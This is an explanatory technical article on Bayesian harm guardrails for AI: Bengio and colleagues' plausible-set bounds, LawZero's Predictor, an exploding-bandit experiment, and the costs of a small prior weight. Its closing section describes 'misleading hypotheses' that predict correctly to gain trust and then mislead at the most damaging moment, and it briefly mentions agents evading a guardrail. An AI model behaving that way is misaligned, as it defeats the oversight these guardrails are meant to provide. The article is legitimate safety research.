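*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer guardrail that relies on the mixture's estimate of harm instead of the dependent-data bound. The design comes from LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio co-leads. The guardrail has no plausible set, takes no maximum over hypotheses and doesn't divide by δ × p₀. The 2026 paper doesn't cite the 2024 one.

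The design centres on the Predictor, a neural network that developers would train to approximate a Bayesian posterior over statements in ordinary language. Given a description of a harmful event, the guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate the event's probability if the system releases an output and if it withholds the output. The guardrail converts both probabilities to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and withholds the output if releasing it would raise the log-odds by at least a set threshold.

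In the machine example, suppose that every hypothesis gives a harm probability of 0.001 if the machine stays at normal speed. Double speed raises the mixture's estimate to 0.0087, which increases the log-odds by 2.17, from −6.91 to −4.74. A threshold of 2 would block the proposal and a threshold of 3 would allow it. A guardrail that took the worst case over all three hypotheses would block the proposal at either threshold, because the log-odds rise by 7.31 under Cracked.

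Bengio, Richardson and colleagues point out that a dangerous interpretation of the evidence pushes the guardrail towards withholding. Here, Cracked does this by raising the mixture's estimate from 0.0027 to 0.0087. But its weight limits its influence, and if Cracked is true, the estimate is still far below the real risk of 0.6.

Unlike a fixed limit C, a threshold on the rise in log-odds allows a probability of harm that depends on how likely harm already was. With a threshold of 1, an output may raise the probability of harm from 0.1 to 0.23, but not from one in a million to three in a million. Measuring the rise separates the system's own contribution from dangers that already exist. It also assumes that withholding the output is safe, and Bengio, Richardson and colleagues say that cases where withholding carries its own risk need a separate analysis.

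The main theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor. A Predictor is dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of harm over the whole deployment by more than a chosen limit, compared with always withholding. The proof groups possible Predictors by their score on the training objective. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and K the largest factor by which training can increase that share within a group. The probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor is then at most K × R. For example, if R were one in a billion and K were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

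Nobody has measured R or K, and neither can be computed directly in practice. The case for a small R is that serious harm would require many coordinated errors. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that gradually harms 100 users, which requires the guardrail to miss 100 dangerous replies to each user. If 1% of Predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, only a fraction 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make all 10,000. The theorem doesn't assume independence, and the figure is only an illustration. But a neural network's errors often have a common cause. If one mistaken belief about flattery produced all the errors, the fraction could be close to 1%.

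The argument for a small K is that training never rewards a Predictor for the consequences of its answers, so nothing steers it towards dangerous ones. This is plausible, but Bengio, Richardson and colleagues assume the limit on K rather than derive it from the training method.

The two papers therefore address different sources of error. The 2024 bounds assume an exact posterior and limit how far its most cautious plausible hypothesis can understate the true risk. The 2026 theorem defines safety relative to the exact posterior and limits the chance that training produces a network that departs from it dangerously. This bound doesn't involve the prior weight of the true hypothesis, and its proof doesn't require the class to contain a correct model of the world, although the paper's wider framework assumes that it does. If the exact posterior underestimates a hazard for lack of data, that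 isn't a failure under the theorem. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) likewise excludes isolated honest mistakes, along with deliberate misuse and the safety of larger agents built on the Predictor.

Risk can also accumulate over many outputs. If the rises in log-odds add up, 1,000 outputs that each add 0.01 would multiply the odds of harm by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that a limit on each output doesn't imply a limit on the whole deployment. Their safety argument therefore requires the separate assumption that a guardrail using the exact posterior would keep the total rise within the chosen limit. They suggest dividing a total risk allowance among the outputs, but leave the details to future work.

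## A test in a simulated bandit that can explode

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails in a simulated bandit small enough that they could calculate every posterior weight exactly. A bandit is a repeated choice among options with unknown rewards. In this one, a reward that is too high causes an explosion, which kills the agent and ends the episode. A guardrail therefore has to estimate how risky each option is while the agent is still learning about it.

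### Ten arms and 1,024 hypotheses

The bandit has ten arms, and each arm has or lacks each of ten features. The simulation chooses the features at random and shows them to the agent. It also chooses a hidden vector v* of ten zeros and ones, which determines the features that count toward the reward. An arm's average reward is the number of these features it has. For example, if an arm has features 1, 2, 5 and 9, and the features that count are 2, 5 and 7, its average reward is 2. Each pull gives a reward equal to this average plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation 1.

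There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible hidden vectors, and each one is a hypothesis. They start with equal weights, so the prior weight of the truth, p₀, is 1/1,024, or about 0.00098. (Two vectors can imply the same average for all ten arms. They still count as separate hypotheses, which the dependent-data theorem allows.)

The agent chooses arms at random using a Boltzmann policy, which gives higher probability to arms with higher expected rewards under the current posterior. The temperature is 2, so the agent is about 2.7 times as likely to choose an arm as one whose expected reward is 2 lower. An episode lasts at most 25 pulls.

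The machine explodes if a reward exceeds E, the average reward of the best arm, so each pull of that arm has a 0.5 chance of causing an explosion. The chance is about 0.16 for an arm whose average is 1 lower, 0.023 if it is 2 lower, and 0.0013 if it is 3 lower. The agent's preference for high rewards therefore draws it towards the most dangerous arms.

The data are dependent because the agent's choice of arm depends on earlier rewards. For example, a lucky first reward raises the weight of hypotheses that predict high rewards for arms with that arm's features, so the agent becomes more likely to pull that arm and similar ones. If the agent always pulled the same arm, the rewards would be i.i.d. As in the earlier examples, the policy is the same under every hypothesis, so it cancels in Bayes' rule.

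### Four estimates of the same risk

Each guardrail rejects an arm if its estimate of the explosion probability exceeds the threshold C. Bengio and colleagues compared four ways to make the estimate:

- The i.i.d. rule uses the hypothesis with the largest product of posterior weight and predicted harm.
- The plausible-set rule takes the highest harm probability in the plausible set, with cutoff α.
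- The posterior average is the mixture's estimate.
- The "cheating" guardrail uses the harm probability under the true hypothesis, which no real guardrail could do.

The i.i.d. rule has no guarantee here because the data are dependent. The posterior average has no guarantee either, but it is closest to what Bengio's group later proposed. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which sets out the plan for a non-agentic "Scientist AI", recommends averaging predicted harm over all plausible explanations.

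The four estimates can differ widely before the first pull. Suppose E is 5 and the guardrail is given this value. One arm has seven features, three of which each add 1 to its average reward, so its average is 3. Across the hypotheses, that average ranges from 0 to 7.

| Guardrail | Estimated chance of an explosion |
|---|---|
| Cheating | 0.023 |
| Posterior average | 0.19 |
| Plausible set, α = 0.1 | typically 0.5 |
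| Plausible set, α = 0.0005 | 0.98 |
| i.i.d. rule | 0.98 |

All the weights are equal at this point, so the i.i.d. rule picks whichever of the 1,024 hypotheses gives the highest probability of harm. With α = 0.0005, the plausible set contains all of them, so the estimate is the same. With α = 0.1, it contains only ten, and the estimate depends on which ten come first in the ranking. The figure of 0.5 assumes that the guardrail breaks ties at random. With C = 0.1, only the cheating guardrail would allow this fairly safe arm.

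### Deaths, rewards and the two settings

Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes and compared deaths and rewards as they varied C and α. Bengio says the results are consistent with the theory. One example calculation shows how the threshold affects both deaths and rewards, even when the guardrail makes no errors.

Suppose the ten arms have average rewards of 5, 4, 4, 3, 3, 3, 2, 2, 2 and 1. For simplicity, suppose also that the agent already knows these averages and that the guardrail is the cheating one. The figures below follow from the rules of the bandit and are not results of the experiment.

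| Threshold C | Highest average allowed | Chance of death in 25 pulls | Expected total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| no guardrail | 5 | 99% | 20 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 84% | 37 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 29% | 53 |
| 0.01 | 2 | 3% | 45 |

Total reward is highest at an intermediate threshold. A strict guardrail limits the agent to low-reward arms, but without any guardrail the agent usually dies after a few pulls and gets no further reward. A guardrail that reduces deaths can therefore raise total reward, even though it lowers the average reward per pull.

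Even the cheating guardrail, which has perfect information, has high death rates because small risks add up over a 25-pull episode. At a risk of 0.1 per pull, the agent would survive an episode with probability 0.9²⁵, or about 0.07, which gives the 93% chance of death mentioned earlier. The cheating guardrail does somewhat better than this at C = 0.1 because no arm in this bandit has a true risk between 0.023 and 0.16. The arms it allows have a risk of at most 0.023 per pull, which gives at most a 44% chance of death in 25 pulls. To keep the chance of death below 1%, designers could limit the risk per pull to 0.0004, which would exclude every arm whose average is within 4 of the best arm's.

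For the same data, lowering α can only make the plausible-set rule more cautious. A low failure probability requires an α so small that the guardrail learns slowly compared with the length of an episode. With δ = 0.01, α must be just below 10⁻⁵. Suppose a false hypothesis overestimates an arm's average reward by 1. Each pull of that arm adds 0.5 on average to the natural logarithm of the odds against this hypothesis. To push its weight below 10⁻⁵, the odds must reach about 100,000 to 1, even if the true hypothesis holds nearly all the weight. That takes about 23 pulls, and by then the episode is almost over. A hypothesis that overestimates the average by 2 drops out after about six pulls, because the evidence against it accumulates four times as fast.

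### Why high estimates can still miss the dangerous arms

Bengio and colleagues also tested how tight their bound is, with the guardrail rejecting nothing. They counted how often the plausible-set estimate was at least as high as the true harm probability, which they call overestimation, and compared that frequency with the one the bound guarantees.

The theory guarantees that the truth stays in the plausible set with probability at least 1 − α/p₀, which is 1 − 1,024α here. Overestimation should therefore occur at least about 90% of the time when α = 10⁻⁴, and at least about 99% of the time when α = 10⁻⁵. Once α exceeds about 0.00098, the bound is negative and guarantees nothing. At large α, the observed frequency of overestimation stayed far above the bound, but among arms with a true harm probability of 0.5, Bengio and colleagues found that the estimates were usually too low.

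Both results are possible because most arms are not dangerous. Suppose E is 5 and each of the ten arms has five features. One arm has five features that add to its reward, so its average reward is 5 and its true risk is 0.5. The other arms have only two such features each, so their average reward is 2 and their true risk is 0.0013. Before the first pull, a guardrail with α = 0.1 uses ten of the 1,024 hypotheses, chosen by a random tie-break.

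For a safe arm, the estimate is high enough if any of the ten hypotheses gives that arm an average of at least 2. About 81% of all hypotheses do, so at least one of the ten almost certainly will. For the dangerous arm, at least one of the ten must give an average of 5. Only one hypothesis in 32 does, so the chance of this is about 27%. Averaged over all ten arms, the estimate is high enough about 93% of the time, but for the dangerous arm, the only one likely to kill the agent, it is too low about 73% of the time.

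In this example, the ten hypotheses include the truth only about 1% of the time. The theorem's guarantee is based only on those cases, but the estimate is also high enough when the set contains a false hypothesis that predicts more harm than the truth. This is why the observed frequency can be so far above the guarantee.

The guardrail also can't distinguish the safe arms from the dangerous one at this stage, because they all have five features. Its most common risk estimate for any arm is 0.16, which is more than 100 times too high for a safe arm and less than a third of the true risk for the dangerous one. With C = 0.2, it would usually allow the dangerous arm. A high overall rate of overestimation is therefore weak evidence of safety. The rate for dangerous actions matters much more, because a guardrail has to stop those.

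The observed rates may also change when the guardrail starts rejecting arms. *What Can Be Enforced?* warns that once blocking changes later proposals, runs without blocking may not show how the guarded system will behave. In the bandit, the Boltzmann policy gives every arm some chance, so the agent keeps collecting evidence about all of them while nothing is blocked. A guardrail that always rejects an arm can stop the agent from collecting evidence about it, as happened with the red button. The theorem still holds, but the extra overestimation seen in the test might not occur with the guardrail active. Rerunning the test with the guardrail on would check this.

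### What the bandit makes easy

The simulation meets the theorem's assumptions by design. The hidden vector is always one of the 1,024 hypotheses, and the computer can update all of them after each pull. With 30 features there would be more than a billion hypotheses, and p₀ would shrink accordingly. With 100 there would be about 10³⁰, far too many to list. A practical guardrail would have to approximate the posterior, and the experiment doesn't measure the effect of errors in that approximation.

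The test also doesn't cover the case where the true hypothesis is missing from the class. Suppose one feature really adds 2 to the average reward instead of 1. An arm with that feature and three others that each add 1 then has an average reward of 5, but no hypothesis in the class gives this arm an average above 4. If E is 5, even a guardrail that uses all 1,024 hypotheses estimates the arm's risk as at most 0.16 when the true risk is 0.5, and no choice of α corrects this.

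The dependence in the data is also mild. The arms never change, and a pull has no delayed effects unless it kills the agent. The agent doesn't look for weaknesses in the guardrail or hide information from it, and nobody can tamper with the record of rewards. The experiment checks the mathematics and shows how α and C behave, but it provides little evidence about guardrails for capable AI systems. Bengio and colleagues don't claim otherwise, and one of them introduced the paper on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, as "basically maths plus some toy experiments".

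### Later tests

As of October 2026, no published test of the plausible-set guardrail appears to use a larger class of hypotheses or learned models. The 2026 paper on LawZero's Predictor by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues is a formal argument. It lists requirements for turning ordinary text into suitable training data but doesn't provide a finished algorithm for doing so. LawZero's research page includes an experiment with language models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, but it tests whether the models can detect disturbances to their own internal activations.

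*DreamGuard* (2026) tests a guardrail that uses a learned model of the world to keep a running estimate of risk as an agent works, so that weak early signs of danger can add up before a hazardous action. On the SafetyDrift benchmark, it scored 96.3% on a measure of whether a guardrail intervenes before the first hazardous action, higher than the alternatives tested. In a separate test, it checked the actions of an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 language model and blocked more unsafe actions without making the agent much less useful on harmless tasks. These results suggest that a learned model can give useful early warnings, but they don't test the bound on harm, because DreamGuard's warnings come from its learned risk estimate rather than from the most cautious of several weighted hypotheses.

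## How the results compare, and what a small prior weight costs

The guarantees in the earlier sections depend on p₀, the prior weight of the true hypothesis, in very different ways.

| Result | What it bounds | Does it hold at all times? | What designers must know | How p₀ enters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor on the truth's weight | How far that weight falls | Yes | Nothing | Floor of δ × p₀ |
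| Ratio set | Chance that the set ever loses the truth | Yes | Nothing | Not at all |
| Mixture forecasts | Total expected error | In total, not for each forecast | Nothing | ln(1/p₀) |
| Forecasts from the top hypothesis | Total expected squared error | In total, not for each forecast | Nothing | 1/p₀ |
| Pessimistic agent | Chance of ever being the first to cause an event | Yes | Lower limits on p₀ and on the copy's relative weight c | (1 − β)/(c × p₀) |
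| Imitator: safety | Chance that the plausible set ever loses the true model | Yes | Lower limit on p₀ | Through the cutoff: α/p₀ |
| Imitator: questions | Sum of the cubed probabilities of asking | In total, not for each step | Lower limit on p₀ | 1/p₀⁴ if α = δ × p₀ |
| Guardrail, weak bound | Probability of harm from a proposed action | Yes | Lower limit on p₀ | 1/p₀ |
| Guardrail, strong bound | Probability of harm from a proposed action | Yes | Lower limit on p₀ | Through the cutoff: α < δ × p₀ |
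| Guardrail, i.i.d. data | Probability of harm from a proposed action | Only after an unknown time | Nothing | Not at all |

### Logarithm or reciprocal

The mixture's total error grows with ln(1/p₀), but a system that must always take the true hypothesis into account can incur a loss of 1/p₀ or more. One example shows both. Somebody wants to run a machine once a day for 999 days, and the learner has 1,000 equally weighted hypotheses. Under the true hypothesis, every run is safe. Each of the 999 rivals agrees except on one day, different for each rival, when it predicts that an injury is certain.

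If the machine runs every day, each day refutes one rival hypothesis. The mixture assigns injury a probability of 1/1,000 on the first day, 1/999 on the second, and so on, and its total error is exactly ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. A guardrail that rejects any run that is dangerous under some plausible hypothesis rejects all 999 runs.

The guardrail can't safely ignore a single dissenting hypothesis. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, explained why in the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), the post that announced the imitator. He imagined N hypotheses about the demonstrator and N decisions. On one decision, only the true hypothesis is right, and the other N − 1 all predict the same catastrophic action. On each of the other decisions, a single false hypothesis disagrees with the majority, which is right. The imitator can't tell these cases apart,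 so it has to ask on all N decisions. If the hypotheses have equal weights, that is 1/p₀ questions.

Cohen replied that the imitator certainly does no better than this and that the bound he had proved is worse. For p₀ = 1/1,000, Christiano's example requires 1,000 questions, while 1/p₀⁴ is a trillion. Some of that gap may come from the proof, which Cohen and colleagues call "fairly circuitous", but no proof can get the bound below 1/p₀ without assuming more about the hypotheses.

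### Starting with safe data

The lower bound on the true hypothesis's posterior weight can start from any time step. If the weight is p_N after N steps, then with probability at least 1 − δ it never falls below δ × p_N afterwards. The designers of the pessimistic agent and the imitator therefore suggest a burn-in, an initial period in which a trusted person makes every decision. Cohen and Hutter say that the burn-in makes the factor p₀ "less of a bother than it appears".

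The table follows the truth's weight through longer burn-ins in the earlier example of 1,000 equally weighted hypotheses.

| Steps of burn-in | Each step eliminates half of the false hypotheses | Each step eliminates one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.001 |
| 500 | nearly 1 | 0.002 |
| 998 | nearly 1 | 0.5 |

With δ = 0.01, ten steps of halving let the designers raise the cutoff α from 10⁻⁵ to about 0.005. Eliminating hypotheses one at a time takes 998 steps to reach the same cutoff. For a million hypotheses, halving takes 20 steps and one-at-a-time elimination takes 999,998.

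Cohen expects learning to begin with something like halving. He argued in the discussion that if the first observation were a paragraph of text, at least half of the hypotheses that outweigh the truth would have predicted something else. Christiano accepted that this phase would last "for a while", but pointed out that the safety case then depends on an analysis that the theorem doesn't contain. Cohen agreed, and thought the argument might be hard to formalise except as another assumption.

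Even when elimination is fast, safe data can refute only hypotheses that mispredict it, so the weight of Fire stays at 0.1 however long people pull levers. If the class contains 1,000 hypotheses that differ only in what the red button does, burn-in does not raise the weight of the true one.

Each restart of the bound adds another failure probability δ, so designers who raise the cutoff ten times at δ = 0.01 may accept a total risk of up to 10%. They also need to know p_N, the true hypothesis's weight. If all the hypotheses started with equal weights and make deterministic predictions, every survivor has the same weight, so the learner knows p_N without knowing which survivor is true. Otherwise designers have to guess p_N, just as they had to guess p₀.

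### Pooling hypotheses that predict alike

Sometimes p₀ is small only because the learner has divided the true distribution's prior weight among many descriptions of it. If 100 of 1,000 equally weighted programs compute the true distribution, each has weight 0.001, but together they have weight 0.1. The learner can merge the 100 programs into one hypothesis and use a cutoff 100 times higher for the same δ. Merging them loses no information, because the data always change their weights by the same factor.

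The exploding bandit contains such duplicates. For example, if no arm has the tenth feature, whether that feature counts makes no difference. Merging each pair of vectors that differ only in that feature raises the truth's prior weight from 1/1,024 to 1/512.

Larger increases in p₀ come from leaving out details that don't matter. Take 1,000 hypotheses about a machine and 1,000 about the weather. A learner that needs complete descriptions of the world has a million combinations, and the true one may start at 10⁻⁶. If the weather has no effect on the machine, the learner can keep only the 1,000 hypotheses about the machine, which raises p₀ to 10⁻³. Bengio and colleagues list a general version of this among their open problems. They want bounds that need only partial explanations, like the stories people tell about what might go wrong, rather than a single hypothesis that describes everything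 correctly.

Pooling stops helping when the merged hypotheses give different estimates of harm. A guardrail that treats Fire and Dud as one hypothesis must use either the average of their estimates, which can understate the danger, or the maximum. With the maximum, the whole group counts as dangerous, however little of its weight comes from Fire.

### The ratio set as a guardrail

The ratio set of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas has a guarantee of containing the true hypothesis that does not depend on p₀. A guardrail could therefore use the highest probability of harm assigned by any hypothesis in that set, without its designers having to guess p₀.

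In practice such a guardrail would block almost everything, because the ratio set also keeps far-fetched hypotheses. In the machine example, suppose one hypothesis matches Sound except that it predicts a certain injury on the first run at double speed. Even with a prior weight of one in a billion, it stays in the set as long as Sound does, so the bound on harm from running at double speed is 1 until somebody tries it. A class that contains every program has a hypothesis like this for every action in every new situation. A plausible set with a cutoff of 10⁻⁴ would normally exclude all such hypotheses with a prior weight of one in a billion.

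The two rules can be combined so that the guardrail consults a hypothesis only if it passes the ratio test and its prior weight was at least w, a limit the designers choose. If p₀ is at least w, then with probability at least 1 − δ the consulted set contains the true hypothesis at all times. Every hypothesis in the set has a posterior weight of at least δ × w, so a plain cutoff at δ × w would also admit it. The combined rule is therefore never more cautious than the plain cutoff and has the same guarantee.

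The combined rule can be less cautious than the plain cutoff, which is 0.00005 when δ = 0.05 and w = 0.001. A hypothesis whose weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.02 is far above that cutoff, but the combined rule drops it because it has lost 96% of its prior weight. The combined rule takes almost no extra computation. It still needs a lower limit on p₀, because the guarantee no longer holds if p₀ is below w.

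### Guessing p₀ too high

With N equally weighted hypotheses, one of which is true, p₀ is 1/N. With a prior that favours short programs, the designers have to estimate p₀ by guessing how long a program for the true hypothesis would be. Cohen and colleagues advise setting α "a few orders of magnitude below" p₀, which leaves some room for error.

Suppose the designers believe that p₀ is 10⁻³ and set α at 10⁻⁵ to keep the chance of failure to at most 1%. If p₀ is in fact 10⁻⁴, the bound α/p₀ is 10%. If p₀ is 10⁻⁵ or less, the bound is at least 100%, so the theorem no longer limits the chance of failure, though failure isn't certain.

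With a prior based on program length, small errors in the estimate can cause this. Each extra bit halves p₀ and doubles the bound. If the true program is seven bits longer than expected, which is less than one character of ordinary program text, a 1% bound on the failure probability becomes 128%.

Guessing too low is safe, but it raises the bound on how many questions the imitator asks. That bound contains 1/α³, so lowering α by a factor of 1,000 as a precaution multiplies it by a billion. Designers can't easily correct a bad guess from experience, whether it is too low or too high, because checking how much prior weight the truth received generally requires knowing which hypothesis is true.

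### When no hypothesis is exactly right

A common objection to these results is that the hypothesis class never contains the truth. Cohen and colleagues themselves count the assumption that it does (realizability) among the main weaknesses of their results.

The assumption is easier to accept for the imitator than for a guardrail. The imitator only has to model one person, and Cohen's post points out that it can be bigger than the person it models. A guardrail needs a hypothesis about the world, which includes the computer that runs the guardrail. Cohen answers that a description of the world outside the computer, given that the computer doesn't physically break, counts as a true hypothesis for as long as the computer stays intact. The description of that outside world still has to be exact.

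For i.i.d. data, Bengio and colleagues suggest replacing the truth with the hypotheses closest to it in relative entropy, on which the posterior then concentrates. With dependent data, a near-miss hypothesis can keep some of its weight too, if it never does much worse than the truth. Let g be such a hypothesis, with prior weight w(g), and let h* be the true one, which may have no prior weight at all. Assume that h* never gives the data more than k times the probability that g gives them. By Bayes' rule,

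w(g | data) = w(g) × [g(data) / h*(data)] × [h*(data) / m(data)]

The first bracket is at least 1/k by assumption. The second is the reciprocal of m/h*, which starts at 1 and is a supermartingale when h* generates the data. By Ville's inequality, m/h* has at most a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ the second bracket stays above δ. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ, at all times,

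w(g | data) ≥ δ × w(g) / k

If g is the true hypothesis, k is 1 and this is the original floor. A guardrail can keep a near-miss among the hypotheses it considers by dividing its cutoff by k.

However, k usually grows. If g falls behind the truth by 0.01 nats per step, the loss after 1,000 steps is 10 nats and k is e¹⁰, or about 22,000. With δ = 0.01 and w(g) = 0.1, the floor falls from 0.001 to about 0.00000005. After 2,000 steps, k is about 500 million. A loss of 0.01 nats per step is small, roughly the average loss per toss from mistaking a fair coin for one with a 0.57 chance of heads.

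The derivation requires a k large enough for the history that actually occurs, whose loss may exceed the average. For the 0.57 coin, the loss after 1,000 tosses averages 9.9 nats with a standard deviation of about 4.5. To cover 95% of histories at that point, k has to be around 30 million, and the other 5% adds to the failure probability. The floor lasts forever only if the total loss is finite. For example, if the loss at step t is at most 0.01/t² in every history, the total stays below 0.017 nats and k below 1.02.

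Actual weights can be higher than this floor, though not always by enough to clear a practical cutoff. In the earlier example, the learner considers two coins, biased 0.6 and 0.4 towards heads, when the real coin is fair. Each coin's loss averages about 0.02 nats per toss, or 20,000 nats over a million tosses. Because the average losses are equal, the logarithm of the odds between the two coins is typically only about 400 from zero after a million tosses, rather than 20,000. But odds of e⁴⁰⁰ to 1 still put the weaker coin's weight below any practical cutoff.

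A near-miss that keeps all its weight is useful to a guardrail only if it also predicts harm well. If g's harm probability for the proposed action is within 0.01 of the true one, the guardrail's bound is too low by at most 0.01 while g is in the set. The likelihood condition doesn't ensure this accuracy, because it concerns only the observations in the record. If Fire is removed from the learner's class in the button example, Dud gives the record exactly the same probability as the truth as long as nobody presses the button, so k is 1 and Dud never loses weight. But Dud's probability of a fire is 0.01, when the true probability is 0.9.

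### False alarms from a smaller cutoff

A smaller α makes the true hypothesis less likely to drop out of the plausible set, but it also admits more hypotheses, any one of which can block an action. In the exploding bandit, Bengio and colleagues found that the plausible-set guardrail with α close to 0 rejected almost every arm, even at higher thresholds C, so few agents died but few earned much. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything and deaths were frequent. Reward rose with α up to a point, but at C = 0.1 it fell again for high α because early deaths cut episodes short. At intermediate values of α, the guardrail performed much like the mixture's estimate. The theorem's guarantee applies only at the low end of this range of α.

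The proof about the pessimistic agent uses altered copies of the truth, each of which keeps a fixed fraction c of the truth's weight until some new action. These copies can cause false alarms if the cutoff α admits them to the plausible set. If α is just below δ × p₀ and the truth still has its prior weight, the set includes every copy with c of at least δ. For δ = 0.01, these are the copies whose programs are at most 6.6 bits longer than the truth's. Each tenfold reduction in δ raises this limit by 3.3 bits.

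More evidence for the truth can increase the number of false alarms, because the copies gain weight from the same evidence. If the truth's weight rises from 0.001 to 0.5 and α stays at 10⁻⁵, copies up to 15.6 bits longer qualify. The guardrail therefore becomes more likely to flag new actions as it learns how the world works. Raising the cutoff after burn-in brings the range back to 6.6 bits, but requires another δ.

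Nobody has bounded how much these false alarms reduce a guardrail's usefulness. Bengio and colleagues list this question first among their open problems. They note that some simple hypotheses may wrongly predict harm from harmless actions and still be consistent with an arbitrarily large dataset. They suggest having a mentor demonstrate harmless behaviour, as in Cohen and Hutter's design. The demonstrations would refute hypotheses that wrongly predict harm from what the mentor does, but not those that do so only for actions the mentor never takes.

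### Hypotheses that mislead on purpose

Some AI safety researchers consider a version of Christiano's example with N decisions realistic. A short program might simulate a world that contains intelligent beings. If those beings worked out that a learner was using their world to make predictions, they could predict the demonstrator correctly for a long time, so that the program gained posterior weight, and then make a false prediction when it would do the most damage. Fast elimination during burn-in wouldn't remove such a hypothesis, since its predictions are correct until that moment.

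Cohen accepted that the surviving hypotheses might be of this kind. The true hypothesis's posterior weight would then be roughly the ratio of its prior weight to that of the misleading hypotheses. He thought it would be acceptable to ask a number of questions proportional to the inverse of that ratio. He also expected many misleading hypotheses to err at the same especially important moments, so that one question would refute many of them at once. Christiano doubted this, because competent deceivers would avoid erring when the imitator was likely to ask.

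Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, sketched a rule that makes the dependence explicit for a choice between two actions and hypotheses that make deterministic predictions. She assumed that the truth's prior weight is at least a known p₀, that misleading hypotheses have a total prior weight of at most ε, and that an imitator without any misleading hypotheses would be safe. For each action, the imitator adds up the prior weights of the unrefuted hypotheses that predict it. It acts if all unrefuted hypotheses predict the same action, or if one action's total exceeds the other's by more than ε, since the misleading hypotheses then have too little weight to have changed the result. Otherwise it asks.

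While the total surviving weight is well above ε, the imitator asks only when the two sides are nearly equal, so each answer removes about half of that weight. Later, each answer still refutes at least one hypothesis, and there are at most about ε/p₀ left. The number of questions is therefore of order

log(1/ε) + ε/p₀

If p₀ is 1/1,000 and ε is 1/100, the first phase takes about seven questions and the second about ten, compared with 1,000 in Christiano's worst case. Christiano agreed that this settles the number of questions when the demonstrator is deterministic. For a demonstrator who acts partly at random, he expected something like (ε/p₀)², because a misleading hypothesis could then shift probabilities slightly instead of making one outright false prediction.

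The remaining disagreement was about the size of ε/p₀. Cohen's best guess was that the honest hypothesis has the shorter program, since a misleading one has to compute the truth and determine when to depart from it. Christiano replied that part of a program can need a longer description than the whole, because a short program can search for a longer one and then run it, just as a short description of a world can produce a complicated person. If honest models take a trillion bits to describe, he wouldn't be surprised if they needed 100 bits more than misleading ones, a difference of one part in ten billion. But 100 bits would make ε/p₀ about 10³⁰, so the imitator would never stop asking.

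Neither of them had a proof, and there was little formal work to draw on. Three months later, in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, Abram Demski (2021) described most research on inner alignment as informal or semi-formal. Inner alignment is the wider problem of training processes that select models with aims of their own. The dispute matters more for the imitator's usefulness than for its safety. If α is small enough, the truth probably stays in the plausible set however many misleading hypotheses there are, and the imitator makes a query whenever they disagree with the truth. Computation may be a harder obstacle than the queries. Christiano expected efficient learning methods to run about one hypothesis at a time, in which case consulting all the serious rivals would multiply the computation needed for every decision by roughly ε/p₀.
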